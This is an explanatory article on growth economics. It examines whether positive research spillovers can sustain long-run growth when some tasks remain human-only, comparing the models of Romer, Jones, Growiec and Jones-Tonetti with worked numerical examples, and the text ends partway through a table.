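# Knowledge spillovers in research and long-run growth when tasks are only partly automatable

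## Ideas, spillovers and tasks that only people can do

A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one person's discovery brings to people who did not pay for it. In research, the benefit is often a head start. For example, a chemist who can look up a molecule's structure does not have to work it out again. Economists call this a positive research spillover, or "standing on shoulders", and it is central to theories of long-run growth, the growth of income per person over many decades. In most of these theories, people do the research. Machines now do a growing share of research and ordinary production, but people may keep doing some tasks for a long time or permanently. Growth theorists disagree about what happens in such an economy, including whether positive research spillovers can keep it growing.

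### Why ideas differ from other goods

Spillovers exist because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but they can all run the same spreadsheet code, which has to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker.

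Much of modern growth theory builds on *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990), which uses the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Suppose it had also doubled the design work to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive. Twice as much of every input would then give three times as much storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it follows from nonrivalry alone, which here means that both factories can use the same design at once.

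Researchers can also use an idea to develop new ones, and this second use is the spillover. In Romer's model, an inventor with a patent can stop rivals from making the patented product but cannot stop them from reading the patent and learning from it.

### The research equation

Growth theorists put all this into one formula for how fast new knowledge appears:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per year, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The two exponents express the model's main economic assumptions.

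The duplication exponent, λ, describes how much research output rises when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The spillover exponent, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects each researcher's productivity. When φ is positive, past ideas make researchers more productive. When it is negative, new ideas are harder to find because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones. When it is zero, these two effects cancel, and a researcher adds the same amount of knowledge however much already exists.

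Living standards rise at a steady percentage only if knowledge does, so the quantity to watch is the growth rate g, which is dA/dt divided by A:

g = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The exponent in the denominator, 1 − φ, is often written as β and measures diminishing returns. The larger β is, the more research each further percentage gain in knowledge takes. Diminishing returns remain even when φ is positive, unless it reaches 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, doubling the stock of knowledge lets each researcher produce 41 percent more new knowledge, but one percent of the larger stock is twice as much knowledge as before. The same percentage growth therefore takes 41 percent more researchers.

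When **φ = 1**, which is Romer's case, the denominator disappears and growth depends only on the number of researchers, so a constant research staff produces a constant growth rate forever. Romer compares two engineers with the same schooling, one working today and one a century ago. Today's engineer gets more done by drawing on a hundred years of solved design problems, and in this model that advantage is exactly proportional to the stock of knowledge. Romer acknowledged how much depends on this proportionality, and called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result". Romer defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no evidence of research opportunities running out, and that theory of this kind could not settle the question.

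If φ = 1, a growing population makes economic growth accelerate. When the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year, so does the growth rate, which would go from 2 percent to 4 percent in about 70 years. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this prediction, because the scale of research increased and the growth rate did not rise with it.

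Jones's remedy was to keep Romer's equation and let φ fall below 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help research, but less than in proportion. Economists call the resulting theory semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside it.

When φ is below 0, existing knowledge makes new knowledge harder to produce. With φ = −2, a doubling of knowledge cuts each researcher's output to a quarter, and keeping knowledge growing at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers. Jones infers a value of roughly −2 from aggregate US data.

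### The long-run growth rate

The steady rate follows from the formula for g in two steps. Suppose a fixed share of the population does research, so that L grows at the population's rate, n. The numerator, L^λ, then grows at the rate λn, and the denominator, A^(1−φ), grows at (1−φ)g. For g to stay constant the two must grow equally fast, so λn = (1−φ)g, or

g = λn / (1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the growth rate of knowledge moves towards this rate from either side. If knowledge is growing faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and g falls; if it is growing more slowly, g rises. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent a year, knowledge grows in the long run by 2 percent a year if φ = 0.5 and by 0.33 percent if φ = −2. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of doublings of knowledge that one doubling of cumulative research input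 brings. In the example with φ = −2, r is 1/3, so knowledge doubles once for every three doublings of cumulative research input.

Neither δ nor the share of people in research appears in the result. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that a country that moves more people into research grows faster for a while and ends up permanently richer, but its growth rate drifts back to where it was. The faster growth can last generations. In Jones's later accounting, population growth explains only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest comes from rising education, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue indefinitely.

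Now set n to zero. The formula gives zero for every φ below 1, positive or negative. Knowledge still accumulates and never hits a ceiling, but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. If growth starts at g₀, then after t years it has fallen to

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + (1−φ) g₀ t)

If growth starts at 2 percent a year, it takes a century to halve when φ = 0.5 and 17 years when φ = −2.

| φ | Output of one researcher when knowledge doubles | Researchers needed for the same growth rate when knowledge doubles | Long-run growth if population grows 1% a year | Growth after 100 years if population is constant (start: 2%) |
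|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | keeps rising | 2% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | 2% | 1% |
| 0 | × 1 | × 2 | 1% | 0.67% |
| −2 | × 0.25 | × 8 | 0.33% | 0.29% |

(All rows take λ = 1.) So in this basic model, a positive spillover with φ below 1 slows the fading of growth but does not prevent it on its own. If φ is close to 1, the fading is so slow that the difference from Romer's case may hardly matter in practice. If φ is above 1, even a constant number of researchers produces explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself rises without limit.

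Economists have looked for sources of lasting growth that do not need more people. Better-educated researchers are the obvious candidate. Jones objects that if a year of schooling makes a researcher, say, 5 percent more productive, then 20 years of it multiply the effective research workforce by a fixed factor, once. Education could replace population growth only if people learned in proportion to what earlier generations had learned, so that a child whose parents had twice the skills learned twice as much per hour at school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for that. Another family of models, from the late 1990s, spreads researchers over a number of product lines that rises with the population. These models produce lasting growth with a constant population, but Jones showed in the 1998 review that they do so only by assuming φ = 1 within each line.

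A more promising route is to look for ways knowledge helps research beyond the direct effect that φ measures. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, model research that uses money as well as people. More knowledge raises national output, and a fixed share of that output goes to research, so knowledge also raises research spending. The exponents for the direct effect and the spending effect add together. If national output rises in proportion to knowledge, and research output rises with spending to the power 0.6, then a direct exponent of −0.5 becomes an overall exponent of +0.1. Long-run growth in their model still depends on population, but the method of adding exponents is general. Suppose knowledge makes each researcher's hour more effective, so that L in the research equation becomes A^θ L. The exponent on A is then φ + λθ. With φ =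 0.5, λ = 1 and θ = 0.5, it equals exactly 1, as in Romer's case, even though φ itself is only 0.5.

We can define the total knowledge exponent as φ plus whatever knowledge adds by making the scarce research input more productive. With a constant population, growth lasts only if this total reaches 1. Much of the disagreement about partial automation is about which input is scarce and how far knowledge can make it more productive.

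### Substitutes and complements

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to say which input is scarce. It measures how easily one input can replace another. If trucking becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to rail, and shippers respond by cutting their use of trucks relative to trains by 3 percent, then σ is 3. This is high because trucks and trains do much the same job. σ is low for an office's computers and the network that connects them, because the office needs the network however cheap computers become.

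The dividing line is 1. The standard production formula with a constant elasticity, for two inputs X and Z of equal weight, is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The office starts with one unit each of computers (X) and network capacity (Z), which produce one unit of output, and then adds only computers. With σ = 0.5, ten units of computers raise output to 1.82 and a hundred raise it to 1.98, but output never reaches 2, however many are added. This is because the inputs are complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer one limits output. With σ = 2, a hundred units of computers raise output to about 30, because inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. At σ = 1, output can grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase in computers raises it only tenfold.

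### Partial automation

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, argues that people and machines can be substitutes or complements, depending on whether automation is full or partial. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021), he considers complex tasks that consist of several steps, all of them necessary. A task with two steps is enough to illustrate his argument.

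Suppose every case at a clinic needs one hour of reading scans and one hour of examining the patient. Machines can read scans, but only people can examine patients. The staff have 100 hours in total.

- With no machines, the staff split their time evenly and handle 50 cases.
- With 40 machine hours, the staff need to spend only 30 hours on scans. That leaves 70 for examinations, and the clinic handles 70 cases. An extra machine hour adds half a case, exactly as much as an extra staff hour. People and machines are perfect substitutes.
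- With 100 machine hours, all the staff examine patients, and the clinic handles 100 cases.
- With 1,000 machine hours, it still handles 100. A further machine hour adds nothing, while a further staff hour now adds a whole case, twice what it added before. People and machines have become complements.

If machines then learn to examine patients too, the clinic can divide its 1,100 hours of human and machine time between the two steps and handle 550 cases. A staff hour again adds half a case, the same as a machine hour, so people and machines are substitutes.

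Growiec uses a smoother version, in which people and machines can replace each other within a step and the steps are complements. The key switch is the last one in the clinic, where people and machines go from complements under partial automation to substitutes under full automation. Partial automation raises the demand for human work in the remaining steps, while full automation lowers it. Workers' share of output trends upward before the switch and downward after it. Growiec concludes that partial automation creates a bottleneck for the whole economy, because the scarcity of essential human work holds back further growth.

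Partial automation here means that at least one essential task can be done only by people, and the human-only share is the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do at a given time. The clinic example also shows that evidence from early automation can mislead. A statistician who observed the clinic only while it had few machines would find that machines replace staff one for one, and could not tell from this that the clinic would reach a limit of 100 cases. Adding machines cannot raise that limit, but it would rise to 200 if new knowledge let a doctor examine a patient in half an hour. The future of a partly automated economy therefore depends on the research equation and on whether knowledge keeps growing.

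### Growth from machines alone

An economy can grow without new knowledge by saving part of its output, turning the savings into machines, producing more with them and saving again. If this process can continue at a steady rate, it is called capital-driven growth.

Capital accumulation alone cannot sustain growth. In the textbook production function, output is proportional to K^α L^(1−α), where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and α is around one third. Doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines. But wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines. Eventually all saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment, and growth stops unless knowledge or the workforce is growing.

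Larry Jones (a different Jones) and Rodolfo Manuelli worked out in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* (1990) what it would take to escape this. The return on additional machines may fall as they accumulate, but it must not fall to zero: it has to stay above some floor that is high enough to make further saving worthwhile. The simplest example adds a second term to the textbook formula:

Y = bK + K^α L^(1−α)

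Each machine now adds at least b to output, however many there are. As K becomes large, the second term shrinks relative to the first, and the growth rate of the machine stock approaches sb − d, where s is the share of output that goes into machines and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. With b = 0.2, s = 0.4 and d = 0.05, the growth rate approaches 3 percent a year, and growth continues forever even with a constant population and no new ideas.

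Whether automation can supply the floor depends on whether it is partial or full. In the clinic with human examiners, machine hours after the hundredth add no cases, while in the fully automated clinic every machine hour adds half a case. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work through full automation for a whole economy. They hold technology constant and suppose that investment can add AI workers as well as machines. They calculate that output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if a country saves a fifth of its income and an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000. They call any growth above 30 percent "explosive", even at a constant rate, whereas the term was used above for growth whose rate keeps rising. Their calculation assumes that AI replaces human labor broadly, so it does not carry over to an economy with essential tasks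 left for people.

### Two meanings of "hardware" and "software"

The words "hardware" and "software" have different meanings in different parts of this literature. In Growiec's models, both terms are very broad. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, define hardware as "brawn", which includes physical labor, physical capital and computing power, and software as "brains", which includes human cognitive work. For example, a bricklayer's arms count as hardware and an architect's thinking counts as software. Other authors, including Erdil and Besiroglu, use the words in the usual computing sense, for computer chips and the programs that run on them.

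"Software is the bottleneck" is a claim about human thinking in the first sense of *software* and about computer programs in the second. Below, *hardware* and *software* have only Growiec's broad meaning, and the narrow pair are called *chip quality* and *AI algorithms*.

### The question and three answers

In Romer's and Jones's equations, only people do research. Romer left machines out largely to keep the algebra simple. Once the equations include research equipment, from laboratory instruments to computers, the result that growth fades for every φ below 1 may no longer hold. The question is then whether positive spillovers can keep an economy growing if its population is constant and people must always do some essential tasks.

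Growiec's answer, from a later growth model, is that any positive spillover is enough, because knowledge and research equipment build each other up.

A second answer is that long-run growth can be no faster than the output of the remaining human tasks allows.

On the third, research on AI algorithms and research on chip quality speed each other up, possibly enough to outweigh the diminishing returns each would face alone.

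## The case that any positive spillover is enough

In *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?*, Growiec (2023) uses a model in which machines take part in research as well as production. He argues that research has been the main driver of growth since the industrial era because it makes workers more productive. If machines could do every essential task in production or research, the accumulation of machines would become the main driver. It is harder to determine what would drive growth if machines could do only some of those tasks.

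### Output, research and machines

The model's inputs are hardware, X, and software, S, in Growiec's broad sense, and both people and machines contribute to each. An excavator replaces a digger's muscles, which Growiec calls mechanization, and a spreadsheet replaces a clerk's mental arithmetic, which he calls automation. The two inputs are

X = G₁(ζN, K)

S = G₂(AhN, AψχK)

Here N is the number of people, ζ is the physical labor each supplies, and K is the stock of machines. In the software equation, AhN is human thinking, which is the stock of knowledge, A, times people's average skill, h, times the number of people. The last term, digital software, depends on knowledge and on the quality of the algorithms, ψ. It also depends on the stock of programmable machines, χK, because a program can run on every computer.

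In this model, knowledge multiplies both parts of software, so a better method helps people think and computers calculate. It does not multiply either part of hardware, so the same method does not make anyone physically stronger.

Three equations then describe the economy:

Y = F(X, S)

dA/dt = A^φ Φ(X, S)

g_K = sY/K − d

The first equation gives output. The second is the research equation, with hardware and software in place of the number of researchers. The third gives the growth rate of the machine stock, where s is saving and d is wear and tear, as before. Research equipment is part of X. In its description of a project on the subject, SGH Warsaw School of Economics gives examples ranging from researchers' laptops to the Large Hadron Collider.

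Growiec assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both hardware and software doubles F and Φ. He also assumes that hardware and software are complements in both. Digging a hole, for example, requires both a tool and instructions for using it. Population, skills, the saving rate, the quality of algorithms and the fraction of each input that goes to research are all constant in the long run.

Some evidence supports the complementarity. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labor in the United States. *Hardware and software* uses an elasticity of 0.83 between hardware and software for the whole economy. That figure is weaker evidence because Growiec and his co-authors chose it to reproduce US growth, wages and the labor share rather than estimating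 it separately.

Automation enters the model through its two inner functions, hardware and software. Within hardware, people and machines are substitutes, so machines can take over all physical work. Within software, they are substitutes under full automation and complements under partial automation. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec describes today's economy as partly automated.

### What stays scarce as machines accumulate

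If the number of machines per person keeps rising, human muscle becomes a negligible part of hardware, and X becomes proportional to K. But in software, computers become so abundant that more of them add nothing, as in the office with a fixed network, and S becomes proportional to the human part, AhN.

With suitable units, the two approximations are

X ≈ K and S ≈ Am

where m is the effective human cognitive input: people times skill, times a constant for the most that unlimited computing can add to their work. Since m is fixed, software can grow only if knowledge grows.

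Growiec's argument depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge raises software in exact proportion. If human thinking is the scarce input in research, research output is proportional to A^φ × Am, or mA^(1+φ). The total exponent on knowledge is then 1 + φ. At φ = 0 it is already 1, the value Romer needed for lasting growth with a constant population.

Growiec's φ therefore measures something different from Jones's. Jones's research equation contains a plain head count, so his φ captures everything that knowledge does for a researcher. Growiec's φ captures only what knowledge does beyond making each hour of thought proportionally more effective. A φ of 0.5 in Jones's equation corresponds to −0.5 in Growiec's, and Jones's aggregate estimate of about −2 would correspond to −3. "Any positive spillover" in Growiec's equation is therefore a much stronger condition than it sounds, since it corresponds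 to a φ above 1 in Jones's.

### With no extra spillover, people hold back the pace

Take φ = 0 first. Dividing the research equation by A, and using constant returns, gives the two growth rates:

g_A = Φ(K/A, m)

g_K = sF(1, Am/K) − d

The growth rates of knowledge (A) and the machine stock (K) both depend on the ratio K/A, but in opposite directions. If machines are plentiful relative to knowledge, researchers are well equipped and knowledge grows fast. But each machine has little software to direct it, so output per machine is low, the machine stock grows slowly, and K/A falls. If machines are scarce relative to knowledge, K/A rises. The ratio settles where the two growth rates are equal, and from then on hardware, software, knowledge and output all grow at the same rate.

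This growth doesn't require a growing population. Growiec (2022), in *R&D Capital*, had already described research and the accumulation of research equipment as a "dual engine" of growth, which can run with a constant population and even with decreasing returns. In the equations above, each percentage gain in knowledge would become harder to achieve if equipment stayed fixed. Because equipment grows along with knowledge, the gains don't become harder.

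The number of people still affects the growth rate. A larger m raises g_A at every ratio of machines to knowledge, so the two growth rates meet at a higher level. Human thinking is scarce in the ordinary sense that more of it would speed up growth.

### With a positive spillover, machines become the scarce input

Now let φ be slightly above zero. The equation for knowledge becomes

g_A = A^φ Φ(K/A, m)

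The ratio of machines to knowledge, K/A, can no longer stay constant. If it did, the factor A^φ would keep rising, and knowledge growth would accelerate until it outpaced growth in the machine stock. K/A therefore keeps falling. Software grows in proportion to knowledge, so it becomes abundant relative to hardware, which becomes the scarce input in both production and research.

Because the two are complements, each machine's contribution approaches a ceiling as software becomes abundant. Call the ceiling b in production and c in research. Output approaches bK, and the growth rate of the machine stock approaches

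g_K = sb − d

This is the formula for capital-driven growth from Jones and Manuelli's model. It contains neither N nor h. The result holds for every φ above 0 and up to 1, the upper end of the range in Growiec's (2025) lecture slides, *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*. A stronger spillover brings the economy to this rate sooner but does not change the rate.

The growth rate of knowledge takes one more step, which Growiec leaves implicit. With hardware scarce, research output approaches A^φ cK, so

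g_A = cK / A^(1−φ)

For φ below 1, this rate can be steady only if K grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which means g_K = (1−φ)g_A, or

g_A = g_K / (1−φ)

Knowledge grows 1/(1−φ) times as fast as hardware. With φ = 0.5 it grows twice as fast, and with φ = 0.2 it grows 1.25 times as fast.

This is Jones's long-run formula, g = λn/(1−φ), with λ = 1 and the growth of machines in place of population growth. Jones's economy needs ever more researchers to keep growing, whereas Growiec's needs ever more research equipment, which it can build from its own output.

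The formula does not hold at φ = 1, because g_A is then cK. Knowledge grows explosively, at a rate that rises with the machine stock. Output still grows at sb − d, because no amount of instruction can raise a machine's output above its ceiling.

People remain essential, since S falls to zero without them, but they no longer set the pace of growth. Software is so abundant that its share of output, which includes the pay for human thinking, falls towards zero. Human thinking can be indispensable and still earn very little because, in this model, the knowledge that multiplies it makes it plentiful.

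US data give some support to the prediction that software outgrows hardware. *Hardware and software* estimates that software grew by 3.5 percent a year between 1968 and 2019 and hardware by 1.8 percent. But the calculation assumes technical progress of 1.5 percent a year and assigns all of it to software. Without that assumption, software grew by about 2 percent a year, hardly more than hardware. A second calculation lets the tasks within each job change over time and assumes technical progress of only 0.7 percent a year. The gap is wider in this version, with software growing by 3.9 percent a year and hardware by 0.7 percent, but it applies West German data on job tasks to the United States and extrapolates the trends linearly. Neither calculation can distinguish φ = 0 from a small positive φ, because the population was growing throughout and the economy was far from any long-run state.

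### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates. Let production follow the complements formula with σ = 0.5:

1/Y = 2.5/K + 0.5/(Am)

With unlimited software, each unit of machines produces 0.4 units of output. People save a fifth of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Research follows a formula of the same shape. If q stands for K/(Am), the ratio of hardware to software, the growth rates are

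g_K = 0.2/(2.5 + 0.5q) − 0.05

g_A = A^φ × 0.05q/(2.5 + 0.5q)

When φ = 0 and q = 1, machines and knowledge both grow at 1.67 percent a year (0.2/3 − 0.05 and 0.05/3, respectively), so q stays at 1 and growth continues at this rate forever. If the human cognitive input doubles, q settles at 0.6 and growth rises to 2.14 percent. Ten times the input raises growth to 2.78 percent. Growth can never exceed 3 percent, the rate with unlimited software (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05).

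Suppose every economy starts with A = 1 and q = 1, and only φ differs. With φ = 0.5, the growth rate of the machine stock rises towards 3 percent and that of knowledge towards 6 percent. With φ = −0.5, both growth rates fall towards zero, and knowledge increases roughly with the square of time.

| φ | Growth of machines and of knowledge after 100 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
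| 0.5 | 2.2% and 3.4% | 2.9% and 5.3% | 3% and 6% |
| 0.05 | 1.7% and 1.8% | 1.8% and 1.8% | 3% and 3.2% |
| 0 | 1.7% and 1.7% | 1.7% and 1.7% | 1.7% and 1.7% |
| −0.05 | 1.6% and 1.6% | 1.6% and 1.5% | 0% and 0% |
| −0.5 | 1.4% and 1.1% | 1.0% and 0.8% | 0% and 0% |

(All rows start at 1.67 percent for both.)

When φ = 0, people limit the rate of growth, but growth continues. Any positive φ, however small, eventually leads to machine-driven growth, and any negative φ eventually leads to a standstill.

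Any positive spillover is enough in the mathematical limit, but a weak one makes little difference over any period that people plan for. With φ = 0.05, research productivity rises with the twentieth root of knowledge, so it doubles only when knowledge has grown about a millionfold. At the initial growth rate of 1.67 percent a year, that takes some 830 years. The machine stock's growth rate takes well over a thousand years to reach 2.5 percent. Economies with φ = 0.05 and φ = −0.05 have opposite long-run futures, but after two centuries their growth rates differ by about a quarter of a percentage point.

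In the example, the share of output paid for human thinking is 0.5q/(2.5 + 0.5q), or 17 percent at the start. The share stays at 17 percent if φ = 0, but if φ = 0.5 it falls to 10 percent after a century and 2 percent after two. In the long run it shrinks by 3 percent a year while output grows by 3 percent a year, so total pay for human thinking stops rising.

### The conditions

Growiec's result depends first on research using equipment. If research used only people's minds and bodies, the growing stock of machines could not substitute for growth in the research staff. In his results, growth then fades if the population is constant and φ is between 0 and 1.

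The model also assumes that machines can do all physical work. Growiec considers this uncontroversial, and the history of engines and motors supports him. But this assumption matters more than the corresponding one about thinking. If people had to do even one essential physical task, human labor and machines would be complements within hardware, and X could not grow beyond a fixed multiple of the population. More knowledge would not help, because knowledge does not multiply hardware in this model. Output per person would eventually stop growing, whereas an essential thinking task that only people could do would either slow growth or stop affecting its pace. The clinic would be a problem for the model because its patients need a doctor's hands as well as a doctor's judgment.

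Saving must be high enough to exceed depreciation, which means sb must be greater than d. In the example, people must save more than 12.5 percent of output. If they saved only 10 percent, the machine stock would shrink by at least 1 percent a year, even with unlimited software, until human muscle again made up a noticeable part of hardware. Knowledge would continue to accumulate, but output per person would stop growing.

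A fourth condition is constant returns, an assumption that rules out duplicated research and so sets λ to 1. If research output is instead A^φ Φ^λ, with λ below 1, then the total knowledge exponent when human thinking is scarce is φ + λ, and growth lasts only if that sum is at least 1. With λ = 0.75, for example, φ has to be at least 0.25. If the spillover were positive but smaller, growth would fade, just as it does with a negative spillover when λ is 1.

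### Where knowledge enters research

The factor A^φ stands in front of the whole research function, and this has a side effect. Because of constant returns, multiplying research output by A^φ is the same as multiplying both inputs by it:

A^φ Φ(X, S) = Φ(A^φ X, A^φ S)

So a positive φ improves research equipment as well as instructions, without limit. Growiec objects in *Industry 4.0?* (2023) that improving hardware means getting more physical action out of the same energy, and that the laws of thermodynamics limit how far this can go.

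*Hardware and software* argues that physical work can vary only in quantity, not in quality. A truck that carries a bigger load on the same fuel therefore counts as more hardware, and somebody has to build it. A more precise tool counts as better software, because the gain comes from directing the action more accurately. Computers have become far more energy-efficient, but Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for each computation, while the number of useful ideas has no comparable limit.

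This argument gives Growiec a reason to treat φ = 0, where knowledge improves only software, as the baseline of the earlier model. The argument is strongest for tasks measurable in joules, such as moving soil or switching transistors, and less clearly applies to discoveries. Thermodynamics limits the work a telescope's motors can do, but A has no physical unit, and a limit on energy efficiency does not by itself limit how much researchers can learn from an hour of observation.

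*Industry 4.0?* moves the spillover inside the software term. The research equation becomes

dA/dt = Φ(G₁(ζN, K), G₂(A^φ hN, A^φ ψχK)) − ωA

The last term, also new, is the knowledge that people lose or that becomes obsolete each year, at the rate ω. Growiec thinks this rate has probably been close to zero since printed books became common.

In the new equation, φ has a different meaning. It now represents the whole effect of knowledge on research, so φ = 1 means that knowledge improves software in research exactly as much as in production. Growiec calls this "no spillover". Spillovers are positive only when φ is above 1, so a value of 0.5 counts as a negative spillover even though knowledge still makes researchers more productive.

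| Research equation | Research output when human thinking is scarce | Smallest φ for lasting growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, people only | A^φ × people | 1 |
| *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?* | A^(1+φ) × people | 0 |
| *Industry 4.0?* | A^φ × people | 1 |

All rows assume λ = 1. The three thresholds are the same requirement, a total knowledge exponent of 1. Growiec's two models differ when the exponent is above 1.

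When φ is greater than 1 in the new equation, software in research again outgrows hardware, and research equipment becomes the bottleneck. Research output approaches cK, without the factor A^φ in front of it. The two growth rates are then

g_A = cK/A − ω

g_K = sF(1, Am/K) − d

(The published version replaces c with the constant for research with unlimited hardware, but the derivation requires the constant for unlimited software.) Knowledge cannot outgrow machines indefinitely, because a falling K/A would slow its growth. The ratio settles, as in the earlier model at φ = 0, and everything grows at the same rate. Software is abundant in research but not in production, where m still matters. This is the dual engine again, and the growth rate still depends partly on the number of people.

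This change removes most of the spillover's effect on growth. With the same illustrative numbers and no knowledge decay, the growth rates become 0.02q for knowledge and 0.2/(2.5 + 0.5q) − 0.05 for machines. They are equal at q = 0.89, where the economy grows by 1.79 percent a year. It grew by 1.67 percent without a spillover, and growth approached 3 percent when the spillover multiplied the whole research function. Doubling the human cognitive input now raises growth from 1.79 to 2.2 percent, whereas in the earlier model it had no effect on the long-run rate. People also keep a stable share of output, and Growiec expects wages to grow as fast as output.

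When φ is below 1, growth in the new model fades, as it does in the old model when φ is below zero. If knowledge doesn't decay, it grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−φ)), so with φ = 0.5 it rises with the square of time. If there is any decay, growth eventually stops because each year's new knowledge only replaces what is lost.

Growiec has used both versions since. *Hardware and software* (August 2024) puts the spillover inside software. His May 2025 slides return to the factor in front of the research function, with growth at sb − d for every positive φ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds on the same framework, gives the more cautious description of partial automation, in which long-run growth still relies on technical progress that makes the remaining human tasks more productive. That description fits the dual engine, in which human thinking stays scarce, but not an economy in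 which machines alone determine the growth rate. The stronger conclusion that machines alone determine it depends on letting knowledge improve research equipment without limit.

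## The case that the remaining human tasks set the pace

Growiec's optimistic result also depends on the assumption that knowledge raises the output of an hour of human thinking in exact proportion. Charles Jones and several co-authors assume that knowledge raises output much less in the tasks that only people can do. Those tasks then determine the long-run growth rate, and a positive spillover can be too weak to sustain growth in an economy with a constant population.

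### Bottlenecks in research

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving sectors expand. When food gets cheaper, people do not eat proportionally more of it, so they spend a larger share of their money on things that have not become cheaper. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggest that growth may be limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve".

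They treat research as a large number of tasks that are complements. Machines do some of the tasks and researchers do the rest, so the research equation becomes

dA/dt = A^φ F(BK, CS)

Here K is the number of machines, S is the number of researchers, and B and C depend on which tasks machines can do. C rises when machines take over more tasks, because the same researchers can concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain. With σ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do makes C four times as large.

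As machines accumulate, they stop limiting research, and research output approaches A^φ × CS, which is Jones's original equation multiplied by C. Automating some research tasks therefore speeds up growth for a while and leaves knowledge permanently higher, but for φ below 1 the long-run growth rate returns to n/(1−φ), which is zero if the population is constant. Automating some tasks raises the growth rate permanently only at φ = 1.

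In Growiec's model, research output instead approaches A^(1+φ) times the human input, because knowledge also makes researchers better at the tasks machines cannot do. An example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) suggests otherwise. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Aghion and colleagues also describe a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. C then grows at a steady rate, g_C, and knowledge grows in the long run at (g_C + n)/(1−φ), which is positive even if n is zero. A fixed research staff covering ever fewer tasks has the same effect as a growing staff, but the share of tasks that only humans can do has to shrink forever.

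### Complementary tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this argument into a model that they can fit to US data. Output combines a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Leaving aside the weights on the tasks, the equations are

Y = Z (Σ Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ = uᵢKᵢ + vᵢLᵢ

In the second equation, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. A machine produces uᵢ units of task i and a worker produces vᵢ. Firms use whichever is cheaper per unit, so they automate a task when machines become good enough or wages rise far enough. Different tasks are complements because σ is below 1. Z stands for all other influences on productivity.

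The list of tasks never changes. A new technology is a new way of doing an old task. For example, farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. They cite a meta-analysis of the elasticity between capital and labor with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds on σ because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

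They also point to computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but its share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. We would expect this if σ is below 1, since the price of an abundant complement then falls faster than its use rises, but the decline does not show how far below 1 σ is. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk's estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for research equipment and research labor is also only an upper bound in this framework, and it is consistent with a σ well above 0.3.

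### What infinitely good machines would add

Suppose that machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. To find the gain, divide the tasks into two groups and write the production formula as

Y^(−p) = X₁^(−p) + X₂^(−p), where p = (1 − σ)/σ

In a competitive economy, each group's share of the sum on the right equals its share of total costs. Call the first group's share s. If X₁ becomes infinite, its term falls to zero and 1 − s of the sum remains. Output is therefore multiplied by

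(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ = 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 0.9 percent. In slides from May 2026, Jones uses the simpler rule that the gain equals the task's share of GDP, which is roughly correct when σ is 0.5 and the share is small.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
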